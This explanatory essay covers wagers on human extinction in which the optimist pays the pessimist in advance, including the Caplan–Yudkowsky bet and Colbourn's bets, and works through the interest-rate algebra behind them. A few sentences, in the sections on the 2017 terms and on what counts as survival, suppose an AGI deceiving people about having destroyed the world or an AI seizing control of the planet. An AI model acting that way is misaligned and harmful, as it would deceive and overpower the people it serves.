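# Betting on the end of the world: wagers in which the pessimist is paid in advance

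## How can anyone bet on an event that leaves no one to collect?

A bet on the end of the world is a wager between a pessimist, who thinks the end likely enough to bet on, and an optimist, who expects humanity to survive to an agreed date. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030 (Caplan 2017). Bettors usually settle after the outcome is known, but Caplan had to pay in advance because neither man would be alive to settle if the world ended.

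### The ordinary bet and where it fails

An ordinary bet has stakes, a test that decides the winner, and a settlement date on which the loser pays. Caplan had made such a bet in 2010 with Robert Murphy, who feared high inflation. If US consumer prices rose by at least 10% over any twelve months before January 2016, Caplan would owe Murphy $100; otherwise Murphy would owe Caplan $100. Caplan reported on the economics site Econlib (2016) that prices had risen by only 9.5% over nearly the whole six years, and declared himself the winner.

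The stakes of a bet imply a probability. Someone who risks $100 to win $100 comes out ahead on average only if he is right more than half the time, so Murphy's side of the bet made sense for anyone who put the chance of such a burst of inflation above 50%, and Caplan's for anyone who put it lower. At 50%, the break-even probability, a bettor has no reason to prefer taking the bet to declining it. Bookmakers express the implied probability through odds. In the decimal system, the odds are the total returned for each dollar staked, and the implied probability is one divided by the odds.

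People have also placed ordinary bets on the end of the world. In late 2012, when a popular reading of the Maya calendar had the world ending on December 21, the Australian bookmaker Sportsbet offered odds of 501 that it would end and 1.001 that it would survive. These odds imply probabilities of 0.2% and 99.9%, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of the bookmaker's margin. According to Sportsbet's press release, *Punter Bets $150 That the World Will End*, published on Scoop, one customer bet $150. A win would have returned $75,150, though the firm's spokesman joked that it might find it difficult to pay out if the world was ending. Customers may not have taken the bets seriously, since the most popular choice in a side market on how the world would end was zombies, at odds of 1001.

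He was right, and the problem exists at any odds. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist each stake $100 on whether humanity will go extinct within ten years, to be settled when the ten years are up. If humanity survives, the pessimist pays $100. If it goes extinct, the optimist owes $100, but nobody is alive to pay or receive it. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at *p* expects to lose 100 × (1 − *p*) dollars, which is $50 if he thinks extinction as likely as not, $10 if he is 90% sure, and nothing if he is certain. He can never gain, even if the optimist stakes a million dollars, because he could never collect it. Since the optimist can safely promise any sum, the odds he offers don't show what he believes. If "the end of the world" meant extinction, Sportsbet risked nothing on its $150 at odds of 501, and the same would have been true at five million.

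Forecasts without money have the same problem. On Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions, the forecast for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, based on about 1,800 forecasters. They may well believe that, but a low number is also the safe one to give, because nobody will be around to credit a forecaster who gave a high number and was right.

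In a talk reprinted in *Remembering Art Cashin* (2024), Art Cashin, who spent decades on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, told a story about such a bet during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Near the closing bell, a rumor spread that Russia had launched its rockets. Cashin tried to sell, failed, and ran to a saloon to tell an old silver-stock trader named Jack. Jack told him to buy when the missiles are flying, because if you are wrong "the trade will never clear." Clearing is the step after a trade in which the shares and the money change hands. If the rumor is false, the buyer has bought stock cheaply, and if it is true, he never has to pay. The story has probably been embellished over the years, since Cashin says he was 18 at the time, but he died at 83 in December 2024 and so was at least 20 in October 1962.

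The real stock market was calmer than the saloon, with US shares falling by only about 7% in the crisis, according to *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2020). The drop on October 23, the day after President Kennedy's address about the missiles, was smaller than some of the falls that May and June. Burdekin and Siklos infer that investors thought a nuclear exchange very unlikely. They also cite polling in which few Americans saw a danger of war, but their 5% figure is from February 1963, after the crisis. We can't tell from the size of the fall whether their inference is right, because Jack's logic could also explain it. An investor who was sure the missiles were coming had little to gain by selling, so prices might have held up even if many investors were terrified.

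### Paying the pessimist first

The solution is to pay the pessimist his winnings while he can still use them. As Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Suppose the optimist pays an advance of $100 today. If humanity still exists in ten years, the pessimist repays $200. If not, he repays nothing and has had an extra $100 to spend in the time that remained.

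The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* compares the payments in the two kinds of bet. Listing them all shows what changes so that the pessimist can collect.

| | Today | In ten years, if humanity survives | In ten years, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet, pessimist | $0 | −$100 | $0 (his $100 never arrives) |
| Ordinary bet, optimist | $0 | +$100 | $0 |
| Prepaid bet, pessimist | +$100 | −$200 | $0 |
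| Prepaid bet, optimist | −$100 | +$200 | $0 |

The last column cannot be changed. If the world survives, the pessimist ends up $100 down and the optimist $100 up in either bet. But only in the prepaid bet is the pessimist $100 better off if the end comes, as he would have been in an even-money bet on an event that left everyone alive.

Dividing the repayment by the advance gives the repayment multiple, *m*, which is 2 in this case. If a dollar in ten years were worth as much as a dollar now, the break-even probability would be 1 − 1/*m*, or 50% for a multiple of 2. A multiple of 4 would raise it to 75%, so only a much gloomier pessimist would agree to the bet, and a multiple of 1.25 would lower it to 20%.

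A dollar today and a dollar in ten years are not worth the same, however, and inflation is the simplest reason. If prices rise by 3% a year, $200 in ten years will buy only what about $149 buys today, so a pessimist who promised to repay double will in effect repay about one and a half times the original sum. Bettors avoid this by tying the repayment to a price index such as the US consumer price index (CPI). At 3% inflation, the pessimist would then repay about $269, which would buy what $200 buys now. Economists call a sum adjusted for inflation "real", and *m* is always a ratio of real sums.

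Even with stable prices, most people would rather have $100 today than in ten years, because they can spend it sooner or invest it (the time value of money). An optimist who put $100 in a safe bond paying 2% a year above inflation would have about $122 in real terms after ten years. If the world survives and the bet repays him $200 in real terms, he earns about $78 more than he would have from the bond. To compare the two more easily, a bet that repays *m* times the original sum after *T* years can be converted to a yearly interest rate of *m*^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling in ten years is 7.18% a year. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky doubles over about thirteen years, or 5.5% a year, and Caplan wrote that he regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure.

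The benefit of an extra dollar, called the marginal value of money, usually falls as people get richer. A common textbook example measures well-being by the square root of wealth. On that scale, an extra $100 lifts someone with $400 from 20 points to 22.4 and someone with $40,000 from 200 to 200.25, so the poorer person gains more than nine times as much. The pessimist can benefit from the advance only through what he does with it before the end, which may not be much if he already has more savings than he expects to have time to spend.

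Many of the people who make or discuss these bets are thinking of AI, and they see extinction as only one of the upheavals it could cause. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People might survive such a change and find that money buys far more than before, or that it hardly matters. *Loans are bets on doom* treats extinction and a utopia of plenty as the same case, because money is useless in both. If people survive and money is still useful, an ordinary bet works. Caplan has one with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether the world economy will grow explosively. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the loser pays an inflation-adjusted sum once the result is beyond doubt. Neither of them needed to pay in advance, since both could still be alive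 to settle the bet after an economic boom.

### Where the idea came from

In August 2007, ten years before his bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky proposed a more elaborate contract in a blog post titled "The Apocalypse Bet". He was complaining about yet another online poll on the date of the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence. He thought the poll was worthless and that a betting market might be slightly better, if only bettors could settle a bet on the destruction of their own market. He proposed that people bet on the date by which trades would stop settling or the stakes would lose all value, so that no referee would have to rule on whether the world had ended.

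In his example, one party thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and the other thinks 2030. The party who expects 2030 pays the other one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value in 2020, the party who bet on 2020 pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. The following results for the party who bet on 2020 assume ten yearly payments in each direction, made at the start of each year.

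| Gold becomes worthless just before the payment due in | Ounces received | Ounces paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 2023 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2030, or never | 10 | 20 | −10 |

One party's gain is the other's loss, and each does best if the collapse comes when he predicted. Counting ounces alone, they break even if it comes in 2025, midway between their predictions. The time value of money moves that date somewhat later, because the believer in 2020 has the use of the early ounces for years before he gives any back. Neither party needs to be much of an optimist, since both expect the collapse and disagree only by a decade about when it will come.

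Yudkowsky imagined a whole market in such bets, where people who expected an early end would receive payments from people who expected a later one until the earlier date had passed. The market could not distinguish between kinds of apocalypse, because an engineered plague and a benign explosion of machine intelligence would both stop the payments, so he suggested asking the bettors for their reasons. If the market settled on a date around 2080, he wrote, he would take as much of the free money as he dared. The economist Robin Hanson objected that such contracts would only reproduce interest rates, and Yudkowsky later conceded the point.

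Garett Jones, another economist at George Mason University, proposed a simpler arrangement on Econlib (2012) that he called "uninsurance". With ordinary insurance, the customer pays premiums and collects if disaster strikes. With uninsurance, the pessimist sells the policy, takes the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. For $1 today he might promise $2 in twelve years if he can back the promise with collateral, which is property that the other side may take if he fails to pay, or perhaps $4 if he cannot. These work out to yearly rates of about 5.9% and 12.2%, so lacking collateral roughly doubles the rate. Jones thought the hard part of the scheme was the pessimist's own trustworthiness. He was less worried about finding someone to draw up the policy, noting that Lloyd's of London already insures against holes-in-one, so insurers already pay out on happy events.

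Jones said nothing about adjusting the repayment for inflation, which matters a great deal for one of the pessimists he had in mind. Someone who expects the US government to inflate away its debts would love to owe a fixed number of dollars, because he expects them to be nearly worthless by the time he repays. Adjusting the repayment for inflation would remove that advantage.

Paul Crowley, the first commenter on the Econlib post, asked how the scheme compared with Yudkowsky's. The pseudonymous essayist gwern replied that it was pretty much the same idea and doubted that either version was the first. He guessed that it was the obvious answer to the question of how to make money from an apocalypse, and possibly just "economics folklore", but he gave no earlier example. Cashin's saloon story is roughly that kind of folklore, but the sources listed in *Remembering Art Cashin* all date from 2012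 or later, and Jack had only half of the idea, that a frightened seller could never collect. If the sale had cleared on the spot, the seller would have left with cash and the buyer with shares worth having only if the world survived, which is very nearly a prepaid bet.

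## What prepaid bets on the end of the world have been made?

Since Caplan and Yudkowsky made their bet in 2017, people have published the terms of at least three more prepaid bets on human survival. The pessimist in all three is Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The optimists are Caplan, Vasco Grilo (who gives to animal charities) and someone who posts as "bruce". Grilo and bruce announced their bets on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible.

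| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | bruce and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2017 | June 2024 | March 13, 2025 | April 21, 2026 |
| Advance | $100 | €10,000 | $5,000 | $250 |
| Recipient of the advance | Yudkowsky | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Colbourn |
| Repayment, before inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | $500 |
| Due | January 1, 2030 | January 2028 | July 2026, then January 2028 | January 1, 2030 |
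| The pessimist repays if | nonaligned AI has not ended the world; any biological humans on Earth settle the matter | Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 | more than one billion biological humans are alive on each due date | same terms as in 2017 |
| Recipient of the repayment | Caplan or his heirs | Grilo or an organisation he picks | bruce or a charity bruce picks | Caplan |
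| Status in October 2026 | open | open | first instalment due in July; no known public record of payment | open |

At the exchange rate Grilo used in 2024, the four advances add up to a little over $16,000. All but $350 went to campaign groups, so at most the two smallest bets gave the pessimist extra money to spend before the end.

### The small print of the 2017 bet

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan published them in full. One sentence states the bet, and the rest covers ways two people might later disagree about whether the world has ended. The terms mention "nonaligned" AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with what people want, and AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

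Under the bet's most important clause, Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" when 2030 begins. The world counts as having ended only if no such humans are left and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is everything in the universe that people and their descendants could one day have used, and Yudkowsky wrote that its loss is what he actually cares about.

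For ambiguous cases, the two men would agree on a third party to judge, and the fate of the endowment would carry the most weight. A single survivor on Earth makes Caplan the winner, so a judge would be needed only if no biological humans remained there but someone was still around to rule. Suppose that by 2030 everyone has copied their mind into a computer, given up their body, and is living happily as software. The endowment would not have been lost, so the judge would presumably rule that the world had not ended and that Yudkowsky owed Caplan $200.

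Another clause covers AI under human control. Caplan wins if a particular person wanted to end the world in a particular way and used an AGI to do exactly that, because the AI did what its user intended. He does not win if someone merely thought that building an AGI was a great idea and turned it loose, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him. The distinction affects who was right about AI but not who ends up with the money. Caplan said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect if the world ended.

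Yudkowsky also specified that the world counts as not ended if everyone still seems to be here and nobody definitely knows of an AGI having done anything. Neither side may argue that we live in a simulation, or that an AGI has destroyed the world and is deceiving us about it.

The remaining clauses would suit any long-term debt. If the government retires or alters the consumer price index, or if the index becomes "totally bogus under the Trump administration", the parties will agree on another index or ask a third party. Without this clause, if prices doubled by 2030 but the official index showed no inflation, Caplan would get $200, which would buy only what his $100 bought in 2017. The clause also protects Yudkowsky if the index overstates inflation, since its stated aim is for Caplan to get back twice what he bet without the sum becoming absurdly small or large.

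If Caplan dies, whoever has the best claim to be his heir can collect. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him. Because the debt rises with inflation and the threshold stays at $200, an heir who inherits slightly more than that could owe more than the whole inheritance.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted Caplan to bet against him

The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to help it do so. Caplan had a perfect public betting record at the time and has continued to bet. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his wagers, credits him with more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades.

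Yudkowsky explained how the bet came about in a comment under Caplan's announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its match with the champion Lee Sedol, and one against Donald Trump in the presidential election. Both times he was on the same side as the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Meanwhile Caplan kept winning, most impressively (in Yudkowsky's view) with a bet that Trump would not concede the election by a certain Saturday. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Caplan always won and he always lost, he should get Caplan to bet on the survival of humanity, so he asked him to.

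This was a joke. Yudkowsky wrote that the origin of the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", meaning that it need not reflect a considered view of how likely the world was to end by 2030. But he added that readers might still draw conclusions from his intuition, when he imagined using Caplan's luck, that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests that his pessimism was real, but it doesn't give a probability. Inferring a 50% chance of doom by 2030 from the repayment multiple of 2 ignores his warning.

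### Colbourn's three bets

Colbourn, by contrast, went looking for people to bet with. For about a year before his bet with Grilo, he had a standing offer on the social network X to take a sum up front and repay double in five years. He was willing to go up to $250,000 but had found only one taker, for about $30.

Grilo explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that 78% of his donations up to then had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He had since come to think that animal welfare was a better use of money, so he approached Colbourn, who was very worried about AI, about a bet, hoping to have more to give. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year for the next decade.

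Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for the rise in US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027. If prices rise by 12% over that period, the repayment is €22,400. Because the debt is in euros but tied to American prices, Colbourn will repay more than double in European purchasing power if prices rise faster in the United States than in the euro area, and less than double if they rise more slowly.

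In December 2027 Grilo will decide whether to take the money himself or have it sent directly to an organisation. He prefers to have it sent, because he would otherwise lose 10% of it to tax. If he has died by then or can't choose, the money goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time of the announcement was The Humane League, an animal welfare charity. The bet runs for three years and eight months, though Colbourn would have been more comfortable with five years. He said in the comments that he had made an exception because he wanted the first bet of this kind to happen.

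*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the 2025 agreement, which is a conditional gift rather than a wager. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, Colbourn's choice of charity, and Colbourn promised to give $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. These amounts are consistent with splitting the advance in half and repaying 1.25 times the first half and 1.75 times the second. Together they come to 1.5 times the advance, compared with 2 times in Colbourn's other two bets, and bruce acknowledged getting less favourable odds than Grilo had.

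The instalments also give the bet three possible outcomes instead of two. A catastrophe before July 2026 would have cost bruce the full $5,000. One between the two dates costs bruce $1,875, assuming Colbourn has paid the first instalment. If none happens before the second date, bruce gains $2,500 in real terms.

The first date has now passed with the world's population far above a billion, so Colbourn owed the $3,125 plus inflation. There is no known public record of whether he paid it. Private parties have no duty to report a payment, so the lack of a record doesn't show that he failed to pay. No other repayment on the four bets has come due yet.

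Colbourn's third bet is with Caplan. The announcement appeared on Caplan's blog *Bet On It* (2026) on April 21, with the pessimist's name spelled "Colburn". Caplan had by then paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The terms are the same as in Caplan's 2017 bet, except that he now stands to double his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen. He considers this a far better deal and says a pessimist should too, since AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

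In the same post, Caplan wrote that nobody since Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him. But in 2024 Colbourn told Grilo that he had already tried to interest Caplan and failed, and asked whether anyone could put them in touch. Both accounts could be true if Colbourn's earlier attempts never reached Caplan. Caplan and Colbourn settled on one thousandth of the sum Colbourn had been offering on X.

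### Earlier bets and private ones

An optimist had already paid Yudkowsky in advance in a bet made before the 2017 one. It is listed in a registry of members' bets on LessWrong, a discussion site where he has long been a central figure. Yudkowsky had remarked that the Earth would not last a hundred years, and when people asked about this, he said he meant the world as we know it. In 2012 a user called MixedNuts paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if he loses.

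The bet covers much more than survival. For MixedNuts to win, the Earth must still exist in its current form, most humans must not have uploaded themselves, and disease, old age, work and natural birth must all still exist. Yudkowsky therefore wins if AI kills everyone, or if it cures ageing and abolishes jobs. Since both men might need to be in cryonic storage for part of the century, MixedNuts agreed to wait for the money until both were available, for example after thawing. Yudkowsky worked out that he was in effect borrowing at 0.7% a year and told MixedNuts that backing out would be completely understandable, but MixedNuts went ahead.

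The registry also lists an even older bet, from 2008, of $10 against $1,000. It comes due only if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without regard for safety and the world survives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that he had made several prepaid bets, worth about $1,000 in total and due, as far as he remembered, in 2027 and 2030. He did not publish the terms. He repays if AGI has not arrived, so these are bets on AI progress rather than on the end of the world, and he could win them and survive. There may well be other prepaid bets, since the table includes only the four whose terms anyone can check.

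Many more optimists than pessimists seem willing to bet. Under Grilo's post, one reader offered to bet against Colbourn for up to six figures, another for $10,000, and a third for between $1,000 and $10,000 if Colbourn secured the debt on something like a building. Some of them said they were worried about AI but still wanted the optimist's side, because they did not expect it to kill everyone by the end of 2027. When another reader asked whether many people would take the pessimist's side, even on easier terms, few, if any, came forward.

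### What counts as survival?

The four bets have the same result if everyone dies or if life goes on as usual. Their results differ for outcomes between those two, including some that AI pessimists fear.

Suppose that a catastrophe in late 2027 kills 90% of the world's population of about 8.3 billion, leaving about 830 million people. The world has not ended under Caplan's two bets, so if things get no worse by 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200 and Colbourn owes him $500. Colbourn owes bruce nothing further, because fewer than a billion people remain. If the catastrophe killed 85% instead, about 1.25 billion people would survive and Colbourn would owe bruce the second instalment in full.

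Under Grilo's test, he is still owed the €20,000 after a catastrophe if Colbourn or any of Colbourn's heirs survives, even if no one else does. A catastrophe that killed all of them would cancel the debt, even if it spared seven billion other people. Suppose Colbourn has three heirs and each of the four has a 10% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives to owe the money is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Family members tend to live near each other and often survive or die together, so the real chance would be lower. The test still makes practical sense, because the debt stands only if someone is left who could pay it.

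Suppose instead that an AI takes control of the planet in 2027 and keeps ten thousand people alive in a reserve. Caplan wins both of his bets. This is a large concession by Yudkowsky, who would still owe $200 even though the AI had taken the whole cosmic endowment, which he said was what he cared about. He agreed to it because he thought Caplan was predicting the survival of flesh-and-blood humans. Colbourn again owes bruce nothing more, and he owes Grilo only if he or one of his heirs is in the reserve. If the AI took control but spared everyone, the optimist would win all four bets.

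Grilo's headline is about AI killing everyone, but neither his terms nor the ones bruce published require AI to be involved. A pandemic or a nuclear war would also release Colbourn from repaying.

How much the population threshold matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is to kill a large share of humanity but not nearly everyone. In a comment on bruce's post, a reader named Nick Laing offered a similar deal at half the size and said he would accept a threshold of five billion people instead of one. The pessimist would then not have to repay after a catastrophe that killed only 40% of the population. Laing doubted that the change would make much difference, since he thought that anything that brought the population down to five billion would probably bring it down to one. If he is right, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Someone who thinks a war that kills half of humanity is much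 likelier than extinction should want much more than bruce got before agreeing to five billion.

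## Is a prepaid bet anything more than a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's announcement of his bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from ordinary borrowing. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" he wrote. A homeowner takes money now and promises to repay more later, and if humanity dies out in the tenth year of a thirty-year mortgage, the bank never receives the remaining payments. Yudkowsky similarly took $100 and promised $200. Sumner thought the bet might differ because two prominent intellectuals had made their predictions publicly, but that without the public debate it was really just a loan.

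If he is right, the terms of a prepaid bet may show only what each side can earn or borrow elsewhere, not how likely either thinks the end of the world is.

Hanson had raised a more general form of the objection ten years earlier, in reply to Yudkowsky's scheme for swapping ounces of gold. An interest rate is the price of exchanging money at one date for money at another. It depends partly on how much people prefer to have things sooner and partly on whether they expect to have to keep their promises when the time comes. Hanson thought that a market in apocalypse bets would just produce another interest rate, in which these two influences would be very hard to separate. A rate of 6% a year could come from patient bettors who saw a yearly risk of nearly 4% that the world would end, or from impatient bettors who saw no risk at all.

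Yudkowsky resisted at first. He argued that traders who were actually thinking about the Singularity might arrive at a different rate from the bond market, which would be interesting to see. Hanson replied that nobody could make traders think about a chosen topic, since they would think about whatever helped them estimate the price. Yudkowsky also thought a bet was more honest than a loan. He would have been uncomfortable borrowing in the expectation that the Singularity would come before the due date, unless the lender knew this was his reason. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that a bank with its own theory about coming deflation would hardly explain it to its mortgage customers. Yudkowsky eventually added a note telling his past self that Hanson was right and the idea didn't work.

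Caplan already saw his own bet as mainly one on real interest rates. He thought it highly unlikely that they would reach 5.5%, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. The data that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish examined support his doubt about rates, since real rates never rose above 5%.

### Why the chance of the end cancels out

Suppose an optimist has $100 that he will either pay to a pessimist or leave in an investment earning a real rate of *r* a year. He puts the probability of the end at *p*. After *T* years, each dollar in the bet has become *m* dollars if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. Each dollar in the investment has become (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars if the world survives. If the world ends, the investment is worth nothing either, since its owner is dead and so is anyone who might have bought it from him. His expected gain from choosing the bet, per dollar, is

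(1 − *p*) × *m* − (1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*)^*T* = (1 − *p*) × [*m* − (1 + *r*)^*T*]

Unless he is certain of doom, the first factor is positive, so the sign of the bracket decides whether he gains or loses. He should take the bet if *m* is greater than (1 + *r*)^*T*, however likely he thinks doom is. Over 13 years, (1 + *r*)^*T* is 1.29 at a real return of 2%, 1.89 at 5%, and 2 at about 5.5%. Caplan's figure is the return at which he would only break even on his multiple of 2.

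Caplan was betting on interest rates only if he would otherwise have kept the $100 in something whose return changes from year to year. If he would otherwise have bought an inflation-protected bond maturing in 2030, he would have known its return on the day he paid Yudkowsky. The bet would then have been a loan at a better rate than the bond's, with some risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't repay it.

That doubt does not cancel, because if Yudkowsky forgets or refuses to pay, Caplan loses the $200, whereas a bond would have paid him anyway. Ted Sanders, another commenter under the 2017 announcement, listed three things the two men were betting on: that they or their estates would remember and bother to settle, that real rates would stay low, and that the world would not end. He thought the first mattered most to the bet's expected value, and the algebra supports at least ranking it above the third.

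Grilo reasoned this way before he paid Colbourn's charity €10,000. He explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he keeps his savings in a global share fund, and that global shares returned about 5% a year in real terms between 1900 and 2022. At that rate his money would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or 1.20, over the length of the bet. The bet promised to double it, so he needed to expect only 60% of the repayment to arrive. This calculation did not depend on his estimate that the risk of extinction is one in ten million each year. Someone who put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 40%, but also kept their savings in shares, would have found the bet just as attractive relative to leaving the money there.

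The pessimist's side works in the same way. Suppose he can borrow elsewhere at a real rate of *b*. With either the bet or the loan, he gets a dollar now and repays nothing if the world ends. If it survives, he owes *m* on the bet or (1 + *b*)^*T* on the loan. His expected saving from choosing the bet is (1 − *p*) × [(1 + *b*)^*T* − *m*], so he should again prefer it whatever the value of *p*, provided *m* is less than (1 + *b*)^*T*.

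Yudkowsky's hundred-year bet with MixedNuts is an extreme case. If he invested the $100 advance at 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $724 by 2112, and he could pay the $200 he might owe and keep $524. Anyone who can get that return and trusts their heirs should accept those terms, even if they expect the Earth to last another billion years.

Both conditions hold, and both sides gain, when *m* lies between (1 + *r*)^*T* and (1 + *b*)^*T*. If the optimist can earn 2% and the pessimist would have to pay 10% to borrow, any multiple between 1.29 and 3.45 suits them both over 13 years, including Caplan's multiple of 2. Even if they agree on the chance of the end, whether at 1% or 60%, they gain by dealing directly with each other instead of saving at one bank and borrowing from another. Over the 3.67 years of Grilo's bet, the range shrinks to between 1.08 and 1.42. A multiple of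 2 is far above that, so a pessimist who could borrow at 10% would be overpaying.

### When the end cancels the debt but not the savings

The cancellation depends on the assumption that whatever releases the pessimist from his debt also makes the optimist's other investments worthless. This is nearly true under Caplan's terms, because the pessimist owes the money as long as any human is alive. Without the survival condition, the contract would be an ordinary promise to pay $200 in 2030, and almost nothing would change.

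The agreement that bruce published is different, because Colbourn stops owing money if the population falls to a billion or less. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 800 million people, some of them in countries where banks and courts still work. People there would still owe their mortgages. bruce might be alive and might still own shares worth something, but Colbourn would owe him nothing. If bruce thought such a catastrophe had a 5% chance, and that $5,000 left in shares would still be worth $1,000 afterwards, the condition would cost him $50 on average. In exchange, Colbourn gets insurance that a normal loan does not provide, against having to repay in a ruined world where money still matters. The higher the population threshold, the more insurance the contract contains and the more the two sides' beliefs about catastrophe affect its price.

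### When the money would otherwise be spent

A bettor doesn't have to compare the bet with another investment or loan. The pessimist may have no other way to borrow. He then has to decide whether a dollar now is worth the risk of repaying *m* dollars later, and his belief about the end matters a great deal to that decision.

Let *d* be the yearly rate at which he discounts later money for reasons other than the end of the world. He may be impatient, for example, or expect to be richer by then and so to miss the money less. A real dollar repaid after *T* years costs him 1/(1 + *d*)^*T* of a dollar today, and he has to pay only if the world survives. He breaks even when

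1 = (1 − *p*) × *m* / (1 + *d*)^*T*

which gives a break-even probability of

*p* = 1 − (1 + *d*)^*T* / *m*

When the discount rate *d* is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/*m*, so a multiple of 2 gives 50% for a bet of any length. At any other discount rate, the percentage also depends on the bet's length.

| Yearly discount on later money (*d*) | Break-even probability, double in 13 years | Break-even probability, double in 3.67 years |
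|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% |

The middle column uses the length of Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan. If Yudkowsky discounts later money at 2% a year, he comes out ahead only if he puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 above 35%. At a 5% discount rate, a 6% chance is enough. At 10%, the break-even probability is negative, so he should take Caplan's $100 even if he is certain that the world will survive. Many people who don't expect the world to end routinely accept much worse terms than the bet's 5.5% above inflation when they carry credit-card debt.

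The essay *You can't really bet on doom* makes the same complaint about Caplan's terms. Some people value the present far above the future, or are bad at saving, so accepting $100 now against $200 in 2030 is weak evidence that someone expects to die. Even if an outsider who knows the terms can rule out discount rates above 5%, he can only narrow the break-even probability to between 6% and 50%.

The shorter bet is more informative. Raising the discount rate from zero to 5% lowers its break-even probability only from 50% to 40%, and someone who took it purely out of impatience would need to discount later money at nearly 21% a year. Some people do, but that claim is harder to believe from someone with savings and investments.

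Shortness helps only because doubling in under four years means a high interest rate. This is easier to see if the risk of the end is spread evenly over the years. Let *h* be the chance that the world ends in any given year and *i* the implied interest rate of the bet. The debt grows by a factor of 1 + *i* each year, and it survives the year with probability 1 − *h*. The pessimist breaks even if (1 − *h*) × (1 + *i*) = 1 + *d*, which gives

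*h* = (*i* − *d*) / (1 + *i*)

For small numbers this is roughly the interest rate minus the discount rate. The equation also expresses Hanson's objection, since anyone can calculate *i* from a published contract, but one equation can't determine both *h* and *d*. The problem is less severe when the interest rate is high. If *i* is 5.5%, the yearly risk is 3.3% with a *d* of 2% and about 0.5% with a *d* of 5%. If *i* is 21%, the same two values of *d* give yearly risks of about 16% and 13%.

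A 13-year bet could have the same advantage, but the pessimist would have to promise nearly twelve times the original sum, and few optimists would trust that promise.

### The interest rates people have agreed to

All four published bets have terms precise enough to calculate an implied interest rate. For Grilo's bet, the table uses his count of 3.67 years. Colbourn repays bruce in two instalments, so for that bet the table gives the rate that discounts the payments of $3,125 and $4,375 to a total of $5,000 on the day bruce announced the agreement. Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn on April 21, 2026, a little under 3.7 years before the repayment is due. The last two columns give the yearly risk of the world ending at which the pessimist breaks even.

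| Bet | Multiple | Years to repayment | Implied real interest rate | Break-even yearly risk if *d* is 2% | Break-even yearly risk if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 2 | 13 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 2 | 3.67 | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 1.5 in total | about 1.3 and 2.8 | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 2 | 3.7 | 21% | 15% | 13% |

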